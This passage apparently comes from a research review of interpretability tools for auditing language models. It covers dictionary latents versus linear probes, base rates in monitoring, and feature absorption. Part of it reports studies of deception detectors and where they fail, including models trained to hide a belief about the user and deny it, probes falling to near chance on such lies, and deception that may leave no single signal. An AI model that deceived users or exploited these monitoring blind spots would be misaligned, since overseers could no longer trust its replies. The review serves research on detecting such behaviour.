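The two groups got different results when the format of the text changed. Bricken and colleagues translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encoded some as strings of characters. On these prompts, the probe on latents had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on latents often coped worse with such changes. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after they translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Bricken and colleagues studied one topic, with a dictionary trained mostly on biology text, so their result may not carry over to other concepts.

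Latents did make it easier to see what a classifier was relying on. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless, because of an accidental correlation in the synthetic training data. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

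### Probes for deception

A reader can usually tell whether a text concerns bioweapons. Labelled examples of deception are much harder to get, because whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model believes.

Several later studies build on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues present a simple statement, such as one about blue whales, as the model's reply, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot detect whether the finished statement is true. Because the words are the same in both cases, the probe has to learn how the instruction changed the model's internal state. To judge a new reply, they average the probe's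 score over its tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold for flagging a reply using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies each reply by its average token score. With the threshold set correctly, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test.

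Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUC of 0.689. On one set, in which the model was under pressure to misstate facts it knew, the AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing. In an example from that kind of test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role. It also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

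Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and partial truth. Picking the best of the resulting probes for each set raised the average AUC to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. In a fairer test on newly generated examples of each type, the probe made for that type beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only 8.

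When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each set and tested them on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. This suggests that the network's signal for these kinds of deception is strong enough for a linear probe to detect. Accidental differences between the honest and deceptive examples within a set could explain some of that performance. Still, the main difficulty seems to be that a probe trained on one kind of deception does not reliably detect another.

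Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, also found that deception corresponds to more than one direction. They repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it and looked for another. This gave about 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in two others. The directions might correspond to different kinds of deception, or the models might spread one signal over many directions.

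A model that lies because of its training may differ from one prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested this by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. For example, one version assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed it held the hidden belief.

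They compared three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The first is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, from Cooney and colleagues, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation vector at its yes-or-no answer. The third asks 50 unrelated questions after the reply and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies judged honest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

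| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUC of 0.75 on trained lies means that it still scored a lie above an honest reply three times out of four, so some of the signal remained. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because the researchers had set the threshold using ordinary replies, and it was in the wrong place for these models. An auditor without labelled lies from the same model would not have known where to put the threshold.

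The first probe was still near chance when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make the models hide the user's gender, so training was not the only cause of the decline. But the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so its weaker performance on trained lies probably comes from the training. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

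Results on prompted lies are more encouraging. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Similarly, Boxo and colleagues' probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason.

These findings partly support the objection that labelled deception may differ from the deception auditors fear. The labels themselves are also hard to trust. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 test collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers several types of lie, and Cooney and colleagues report that probes were near chance on many of them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one type in which a model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. That is a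 lie, but many developers would want the model to withhold the answer. In other cases, a probe may fail because there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said.

To label a reply as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. Test collections therefore contain only lies that someone can detect in some other way, and better data collection won't easily remove this circularity.

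Defenders of probes can reply that an auditor doesn't need certainty about what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues think detectors are far from being able to justify confident claims about a model's beliefs, but could plausibly be useful alongside other tools. They also suggest training probes on many different models that have learned to deceive, which might make the probes less dependent on one kind of lie.

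### Searching for a behaviour that is one in 100,000

A probe that works well on balanced test data can still be hard to use when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose a model deceives its user in one of every 100,000 replies, and a probe catches 95% of the deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 10 million replies, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 honest replies, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

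In general, if a behaviour occurs in a share p of replies and the probe has recall r and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

With r = 0.95 and f = 0.01, this gives:

| Replies with the behaviour | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% |

If one reply in 100,000 is dishonest, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 105,000 for half the flags to be correct. To be 95% confident that a probe's rate was below that level, an auditor would need to see no false alarms on about 315,000 honest replies, far more than the usual test collections contain. Raising recall without lowering the false-alarm rate would hardly help, since even with perfect recall about 99.9% of the flags would still be wrong.

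A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If another detector with the same error rates examined everything the probe flagged, about 90 deceptive replies and 1,000 honest ones would remain, so 8% of the flags would be correct. A third such detector would raise this to about 90%, while still catching 86 of the original 100 deceptive replies. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If fiction causes errors in one deception probe, it may well cause them in the next.

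The table also shows why it helps to choose the inputs. If an auditor can set up situations in which the model deceives one time in ten, most of the same probe's flags will be correct. The base-rate problem is therefore much milder in these tests than when a company monitors ordinary use. But this only works if the auditor can guess which situations are likely to bring out the behaviour.

### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

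A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can't train one to detect a concept they haven't thought of. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are most useful for finding such concepts. They point out that the disappointing results for dictionaries, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, come from tasks in which researchers name a concept in advance. Probes have an advantage in those tasks because they can use everything in the activation vector, while a dictionary's reconstruction loses some of it.

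Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer to a particular question, even if the idea itself is familiar. They describe a study in which researchers used a dictionary to find which features of a chatbot's replies predicted people's preferences, and discovered that the preference data often favoured toxic replies. Toxicity is a familiar idea, but a researcher might not have thought to check whether people were rewarding it.

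Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. A researcher can still get the idea of a concept from a latent that responds to only some of the texts containing it, and can then test the idea by labelling texts directly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that others may consider known concepts more important, and that dictionaries may yet become competitive at detecting those too.

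In an audit, a dictionary can suggest a concept only if it has a latent for it, so the previous section's limit on rare concepts applies again when the dictionary is trained on ordinary text. Probes can handle rare concepts that someone has named, and dictionaries can reveal unnamed concepts that are fairly common, but both methods can miss a concept that is rare and unexpected.

Oversampling partly closes this gap, because the auditor needs to name only a broad topic, as Anthropic's researchers did with bioweapons. An auditor could discover specific dangers within a suspected area this way, but not dangers in an area nobody suspected.

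A different approach is to learn what normal replies look like and flag anything unusual. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, did this without training on any unsafe examples. They ran about 206,000 safe texts through each of six language models and recorded how strongly an SAE's latents were active at the end of the model's reply. They clustered similar replies and kept only the latents that were active most often. A new reply's suspicion score is its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, measured on those latents.

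This works because similar replies tend to activate the same latents, a property that Chen and colleagues call local sparsity. The dictionary for Llama 3 8B had about 16,000 latents, but within a typical cluster, 22 dimensions captured 90% of the variation in the most active latents. The method discards rare latents and detects danger only through unusual activity in common ones, so it doesn't need a latent for the dangerous concept.

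On the five larger models, the new method's AUC for telling harmful from safe replies was between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on labelled harmful examples. When each method wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, the gap was wider, with the probe catching 91–96% of harmful replies and the new method 26–68%. A version of the new method that adjusts the dictionary separately for each cluster caught 45–72%. The dictionary may not be essential, since a standard statistical model of the activation vectors had nearly the same average AUC.

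Unusual replies are often harmless. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that the simpler version had not seen in training, its AUC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the method tended to rate the harmless examples as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, raised the AUC to at least 0.96. But this again requires labelled examples of harm, which an auditor won't have for a danger nobody has thought of.

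## The view that networks do not store one unit per concept

The estimate of a billion latents assumes that a network has a separate feature for each concept and that a large enough dictionary would recover them all. Some researchers doubt that networks have such a set of features. If they are right, there is no fixed number of latents that a rare concept needs.

### Concepts built from other concepts

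The earlier example of New York City, identified by the latents "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", shows composition, or building one concept out of others. Composition lets a network use far fewer directions than concepts. For example, 70 directions, one for each of 50 states and 20 kinds of place, can describe 1,000 combinations.

Composition also weakens the link between rarity and dictionary size. Two independent features that each occur once in 32,000 tokens occur together about once in a billion. Under the inverse rule, a dictionary with about 32,000 alive latents would have roughly even odds of containing each feature, but it would need about a billion to have the same odds of containing a single latent for the combination. An auditor who knew which two latents to watch might therefore find a very rare concept with a small dictionary.

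It is hard to know which two latents to look for. A set of 32,000 latents contains more than 500 million pairs, and most pairs that are active together are harmless. Even when both latents are active, their descriptions may not apply to the same thing. For instance, a sentence about flying from Chicago to a village in New York state might activate both latents in the example. A probe can learn a combination by adding the two directions and setting a threshold that neither reaches alone, but only after someone has specified the combination.

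Adding latents to a dictionary can hide the fact that a network builds concepts from simpler parts. Lewis Smith imagines a network with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with enough latents may learn the nine combinations, such as "red circle", instead of the six directions the network uses. Each combination would look like a real, specific concept and would be rarer than its parts. The narrow latents that appear in larger dictionaries could be combinations of this kind. Gao and colleagues pointed out that, in the extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every training example.

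### The strong feature hypothesis

The argument from composition still allows the network to have a definite set of basic directions, but lsgos also questions whether such a set exists. The weak version of the hypothesis is that networks represent many things as directions, and there is plenty of evidence for it. The strong version is that everything the network computes with has its own direction. Researchers often add that a person could understand each direction in isolation. If all of this were true, auditors could establish that a model is safe by checking a complete catalogue of its features.

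It is hard to say what would belong in such a catalogue. Even if "dog" is a simple concept, "greyhound" could be another one or a kind of dog with some extra properties. Some directions might also not correspond to anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have something similar that nobody could interpret from the passages that activate it.

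The objection that matters most for audits comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something tacitly if it reliably behaves in a certain way without any part of it standing for the rule or goal involved. For example, when the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a long search favoured it, the preference shows up in the final decision, but the reasons may not be stored anywhere in the program. Similarly, animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal.

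A language model might similarly deceive people without having a direction for "deception", by leaving out awkward facts, agreeing too readily and sounding more certain than it should. A catalogue of its features would then contain nothing alarming, and a probe might have no single signal to learn.

This argument is about what is possible, and its examples are quite different from language models. AlphaZero runs its search as an explicit procedure, and lsgos would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. Natarajan and colleagues also got near-perfect scores when they trained and tested probes on the same kind of deception, which suggests that at least some deception leaves an explicit signal. In a later review, though, lsgos thought the post had been too cautious and its title should have called the strong hypothesis wrong.

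The objection weakens guarantees that a model is safe more than it weakens discoveries of particular concepts. Even if the strong hypothesis is false, an auditor learns something by finding a direction for bioweapons. But failing to find a direction for deception doesn't show that the model won't deceive anyone.

### Splitting and absorption

Even when the network has a direction for a concept, the dictionary may split the concept among several latents. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, eleven latents replaced the single one for San Francisco. An auditor who watched only one of the eleven would miss most text about the city, and would catch only 9% of it if the latents divided the text equally. The auditor could instead find all eleven and watch for any of them. This is tedious but possible, because finding a latent for one part of the city suggests that there are others.

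Absorption is harder to notice. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S. It may not activate on "short" and "small" because latents for those words activate instead. A researcher who looks at the texts that activate it most would still take it for a latent for words that start with S.

Suppose a network has a direction g for deception in general and a perpendicular direction h for whatever is specific to scam emails, both of length 1. On a scam email, the activation vector is g + h. The dictionary can rebuild it with two latents, one for each direction, or with a single latent that points along (g + h)/√2 and has strength √2. Both give the same vector, but the sparsity penalties differ:

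two latents: λ(1 + 1) = 2λ  one combined latent: λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

Training therefore favours the combined latent. The effect is similar in dictionaries that keep only the k largest strengths, because the combined latent takes up one of the k places instead of two. The same saving explains why a dictionary might learn a "red circle" latent.

Suppose 100 deceptive replies include 25 scams and 15 cases of insincere flattery, and each of these two kinds has its own combined latent. The general "deception" latent still fires on the other 60 replies but misses all 40 of these. An auditor who checks the latent's strongest examples will find them all deceptive and may trust it completely. Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help, because the latent's activation on the 40 is zero. Collecting more scams doesn't help either.

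This is not necessarily worse for rare kinds of deception. A combined latent reduces the penalty only on tokens where its particular kind occurs, so common kinds are more likely to get one. The general latent would still represent any kind too rare to have its own.

Jin and colleagues tested 26 features from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that represent the first letters of words, and found that absorption was not higher for rarer letters. The absorption rate for Q, J and X was below 0.1, no higher than for common letters such as C and S. If anything, the rate rose slightly with letter frequency. The rank correlation was 0.40 (p = 0.04), but the ordinary correlation of 0.30 could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

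The test covers one layer of one model and has only 26 data points. Spelling is also very different from deception, and even words that begin with X are thousands of times more common than a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Absorption rates also vary a lot between models. With the same kind of dictionary, Jin and colleagues measured average rates of 0.19 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.15 on Llama 3 8B, but only 0.007 on Qwen3-8B. An auditor can't assume that a rate measured on one model holds for another.

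### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts correspond to a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold, rather than a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, an age or a day of the week. The activation vectors for each quantity lay along a manifold, with similar values close together. The days of the week formed a loop. When the researchers moved the activation vector gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the manifold's shape seems to affect them.

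A dictionary can represent a loop with a few latents that are active together and whose relative strengths give the position. It can also tile the loop with many latents, each covering a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries do some of both. No single latent then represents the whole concept, so an auditor has to find the group that does. The researchers could often recover such groups without labels by looking for latents that tend to fire together or exclude one another.

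Tiling could also use up latents that rare concepts need. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a decision about how to share out N latents. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the dictionary minimises

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

Here Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on feature i when it is present. A discrete feature gains nothing from a second latent, so in the discrete case described earlier, N latents go to the N most common features. For a manifold, the loss might instead fall gradually, as n^−β, so that even the thousandth latent reduces it slightly. If the manifold is very common, that small reduction can lower the overall loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would.

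In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete, with frequencies proportional to i^−1.5. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A rough calculation gives the same result. Adding a latent to the manifold stops being worthwhile when it reduces the loss by no more than a latent for the next discrete feature would. If the manifold has n latents and the dictionary has found D features, that happens when

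β n^−(1+β) = D^−1.5

Setting β to 0.05 and n to 97 million gives a D of about 2.9 million. The manifold takes up 97% of the dictionary. Without the manifold, the dictionary would have found 100 million features, and the rarest would have been about 200 times rarer than the rarest it found with the manifold.

The problem is less extreme when every feature is a manifold with the same β, but it can remain. If frequencies fall as i^−(1+α) and β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.

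Michaud and colleagues don't know which case applies to real networks. They estimated α from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, the firing rate fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in the other. They took this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, which would make the bad case possible. But by their own formula the exponent should equal −(1 + α), so these exponents would make α negative, which rules out the bad case over that range of ranks. Firing rates are also uncertain evidence, because splitting and absorption change them.

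The evidence on β is more reassuring. The value of 0.05 comes from artificial data in which all points lay on a hollow sphere with six to eight dimensions, and such spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents. Real features seem to vary in strength, and when the researchers modelled this by also letting the points vary in distance from the centre, the dictionary stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension. If tiling were common, many latents should also have nearly identical directions, but few did in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a very close neighbour, but in the one the researchers examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. Manifolds are probably a bigger problem for interpreting latents than for the number of latents left for rare concepts.

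### The part that dictionaries fail to rebuild

Olah used "dark matter" for rare features that dictionaries miss. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) applied the term to everything a dictionary fails to reconstruct, and asked what it consists of. Using public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted each reconstruction from the original activation vector and tried to predict the remainder from the original vector.

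A linear formula accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the remainder, depending on the dictionary, and a linear prediction of the remainder's squared length usually accounted for 70–95% of the variance in that length. Engels and colleagues concluded that dictionaries largely fail to learn some large regions of the activation space. If the remainder consisted only of many unrelated rare features, each missing because it had too few examples, one might not expect so simple a formula to predict so much of it.

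Larger dictionaries also had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well. This fits the idea that some tokens have a structure that dictionaries can't capture, but it would also happen if certain tokens activate unusually many rare features that both dictionaries lack.

The part of the error that the linear formula couldn't predict is better evidence against the simple picture. In the middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active latents per token stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on this part alone, the reconstructions were worse and the latents harder to interpret than for the predictable part, so it seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. It still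 affects the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't just harmless noise.

If this pattern continues, widening a dictionary will reduce only some of the error. But the study provides little evidence about any particular rare concept, because it used about 247,000 activation vectors. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of appearing among them. A dictionary could miss such a concept completely without noticeably changing these averages.

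### Dictionaries that disagree

If networks had a definite list of features, two dictionaries trained on the same network and the same text should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, and counted the two as the same if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

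For dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a counterpart in another run, compared with 42% for a smaller dictionary on the 160-million-parameter model Pythia. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents had appeared in no other run. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it, which is evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries will converge on a definitive list.

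Paulo and Belrose found mixed evidence on whether latents for rare concepts are the least consistent across runs. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine runs, and those that fired least often in only one. Between these extremes, however, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that appeared in every run.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer link in a larger comparison. Most of the unstable latents responded to infrequent surface details of the text, and removing any one of them had little effect. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activation vectors and predict the next token. This is somewhat reassuring for explaining the model's ordinary behaviour, but less so for an auditor, who cares about rare events.

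Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, as a group, occupied the same low-dimensional regions in every run, but that each run divided these regions up differently. Much the same would happen with a manifold, which different runs can tile in different but equally good ways. A rare concept might therefore lie in a region that every dictionary covers but have its own latent in only some of them. The researchers also made dictionaries more stable, without losing reconstruction quality, by pooling distinct latents from several runs.

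Some of the instability has a more mechanical cause. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the language model's predictions. In the models where one direction dominates the activation vectors, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Delisle and Tan had expected the most important latents to be the most consistent.

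A dictionary can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. If the direction is (1, 0), one latent pointing that way can rebuild it. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 5/6, can also rebuild it because their second components cancel. The starting weights determine which solution training reaches. Removing one of the two latents leaves the other's second component uncancelled, which damages predictions and makes the removed latent look important.

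Subtracting the dominant direction before training and restoring it afterwards raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. In GPT-2, a small penalty on the latents' strengths had a similar effect, because it favors the single latent, with a strength of 1, over the two-latent solution, with a total strength of 1.67. The dictionaries still do not fully agree, since only 44–68% of all latents had a match even after the subtraction. An auditor can trust the corrected ranking of the most important latents more than the original, but latents for rare concepts are unlikely to be near the top of either.

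*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the safety-related latents that Anthropic's 2024 study listed for its smallest and largest dictionaries. Of the 22 listed for the smallest, 7 had a counterpart in the list for the largest. Latents for phishing, betrayal and uranium enrichment had none. This is weak evidence of instability, because Anthropic published only selected examples from each dictionary. A commenter gave 80% odds that someone with full access would find at least some of the missing counterparts. The matches were also loose. One paired "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with people "fooling, tricking, or deceiving others".

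### The reply from those who defend dictionaries

Defenders can accept most of these findings and blame them on the way people train dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs are one attempt to improve this training. They require nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activation vector on their own. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the subsets contained 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of all latents. If a latent in the smallest subset fails to activate where it should, more specific latents outside the subset can't make up for it, because the subset has to reconstruct the vector without them.

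On Gemma 2 2B, this design reduced the average absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.04, with slightly worse reconstruction. Jin and colleagues' own method, C2R, reached 0.07 without worsening reconstruction. It adds a penalty that is larger when latents with similar directions split a concept. One latent with strength 1 that covers 100 tokens contributes √100 = 10 to the penalty, while two similar latents that cover 50 tokens each contribute 2√50 ≈ 14 in total. The ordinary sparsity penalty is the same in both cases.

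Both methods should make a general "deception" latent more reliable, but they help less with rare, specific concepts. Nesting a dictionary does not add latents, and the small inner subsets will presumably represent the most common concepts.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the stronger claim that there is a definite list of features. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set, and that the network uses these directions in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that this description is essentially unique. Any smaller set of directions that describes the vectors equally well must use at least twice as many directions on some inputs. They call the features in the unique description atoms.

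They also prove that a dictionary should recover more atoms as it grows, starting with the most common. This explains why dictionaries can differ so much and still reflect the same underlying list. It also answers lsgos, who had remarked that the strong hypothesis seems to predict that wide enough dictionaries will converge, but that nobody had found evidence of such convergence.

Peng and colleagues looked for such evidence by training dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components, a standard statistical alternative, shared at most 15% and usually close to zero.

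The theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting will come back when the dictionary is large enough. The table covers the general latent for the prefix "a" in one of the two embedding models. Each entry is the share of examples with a given two-letter prefix on which that latent fired.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
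| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the general latent. In the largest, the specific and general latents coexisted. The larger dictionaries also allowed more latents to be active at once, and when Peng and colleagues allowed as many in the smaller ones, the dip disappeared. They suspect that the concept of San Francisco split into so many latents because the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's dictionaries was too strong.

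These are the best results yet for a definite list, but they come from embedding models. Nobody has yet repeated the tests on a language model's token-by-token activity, where Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as dictionaries grew. The matches also don't show that every concept is an atom or a combination of atoms, and an auditor still couldn't rule out tacit deception.

The theory also offers little hope of recovering rare concepts, because dictionaries recover the most common atoms first. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to i^−1.5, the proof guarantees recovery only of a number of atoms proportional to the cube root of the number of latents, so a thousand times more latents would guarantee only ten times as many atoms. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the proof guarantees. But even if Peng and colleagues are right about the list,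 and the network stores a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens as its own atom, that atom would be among the last that a growing dictionary recovered.

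## What efficient coding predicts for a rare but important concept

The inverse rule and the debate about atoms concern what a dictionary recovers, but a dictionary can recover a concept only if the network encodes it. It therefore also matters whether a system with limited resources should devote any of them to something rare. Neuroscientists have studied this question since the 1950s through the theory of efficient coding, which holds that a nervous system allocates its limited resources to convey the most useful information about its usual inputs. Many versions of the theory predict that few cells will represent rare things, but that those cells will respond at least as strongly as the cells that represent common things.

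### Barlow's hypothesis

The physiologist Horace Barlow set out the idea of efficient coding in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). He proposed that sensory relays recode messages to use as few nerve impulses as possible on average while losing little information. Common inputs then produce few impulses, and rare ones may produce many.

Barlow's smallest example is a relay with two fibres coming in and two going out. In a short interval, each fibre either carries an impulse or doesn't, so there are four possible incoming messages. There are 24 ways to pair these with the four outgoing messages without losing information. The pairings that use the fewest impulses on average assign no impulses to the most common message and an impulse in both fibres to the rarest. If the messages occur 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% of the time, these pairings average 0.11 impulses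 per interval. Swapping the outputs of the most common and rarest messages would raise the average to 1.89.

On this hypothesis, a rare input can be loud and can activate many units at once. That is affordable because it seldom happens.

The efficient coding hypothesis is based only on how often a message occurs. Barlow proposed a separate "password" hypothesis for signals that are especially important to the animal, in which some relays detect a few key stimuli and ignore the rest. For instance, a frog snaps at small moving objects, and he suggested that certain cells in its retina might detect things worth snapping at.

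Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow concluded that the original hypothesis had overemphasized compression and saving neurons. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, but the primary visual cortex probably has about a billion neurons. Compression also makes it harder to learn about rare events, because a brain has to count an event separately from others to know how often it happens. Ten on-off units can distinguish 1,024 inputs, but if they do, each unit is on for half of them. In a simple model by Gardner-Medwin and Barlow, reliable counting took about as many units as inputs, or about 1,000 instead of ten. An animal that has to learn what a rare event means may therefore need a unit that responds to little else.

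### Dividing up cells and spikes

Barlow's hypothesis leaves open how many neurons should represent a rare stimulus. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2012) works this out for neurons that respond to one continuous quantity, such as the orientation of a line. A value s occurs with probability p(s). Each neuron responds most to one preferred value and less to values further from it.

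The population has two adjustable properties at each value of s. The density d(s) is the number of neurons that prefer values near s, and the gain g(s) is how fast those neurons fire at their peak. Where neurons are denser, each one responds to a narrower range. The precision of the population, which Ganguli and Simoncelli measure by a quantity called Fisher information, is then approximately

J(s) ∝ d(s)² g(s)

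Doubling the gain doubles the number of spikes, and so doubles the information, J. Doubling the density makes each neuron's response change twice as steeply with s, which quadruples the information because information is proportional to the square of the steepness. The discrimination threshold, the smallest difference in s that an observer could reliably detect from the responses, is proportional to 1/√J.

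There are two budgets, one for neurons and one for spikes:

∫ d(s) ds = N  ∫ p(s) g(s) ds = R

A neuron takes up part of N whether or not its preferred stimulus appears, but a high gain adds spikes only when it does. Responding strongly to a rare stimulus therefore adds few spikes on average, while dedicating more neurons to it uses as much of N as it would for a common stimulus.

The best way to allocate the budgets depends on the goal. To convey as much information as possible, the population should maximise the average of log(d²g). An extra neuron at s adds 2p/d to this average. At the optimum this increase is the same for every s, so d is proportional to p. Extra gain at s adds p/g and uses p of its budget. The increase per unit of budget is therefore 1/g, which must also be the same for every s, so g is constant. The threshold is then proportional to 1/p.

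If the goal is to make the average squared threshold as small as possible, the population should minimise the average of 1/(d²g). The same method gives

d ∝ p^(1/2)  g ∝ p^(−1/2)  threshold ∝ p^(−1/4)

Ganguli and Simoncelli also derived solutions for a general family of goals. As the penalty on the largest thresholds increases, the exponents approach 1/3 for density, −2/3 for gain and 0 for the threshold. The table compares a stimulus with one that is 1,000 times more common.

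| Goal | Cells for the rarer stimulus | Gain of each cell | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most information | 1,000 times fewer | the same | 1,000 times larger |
| Smallest average squared threshold | about 32 times fewer | about 32 times higher | about 5.6 times larger |
| Limit in which only the largest thresholds matter | 10 times fewer | 100 times higher | the same |

In all three rows, the rare stimulus gets fewer cells than a common one but a response at least as strong. The threshold measures how well the population distinguishes neighbouring values, so a rare stimulus gets a coarse representation, but not necessarily a faint one.

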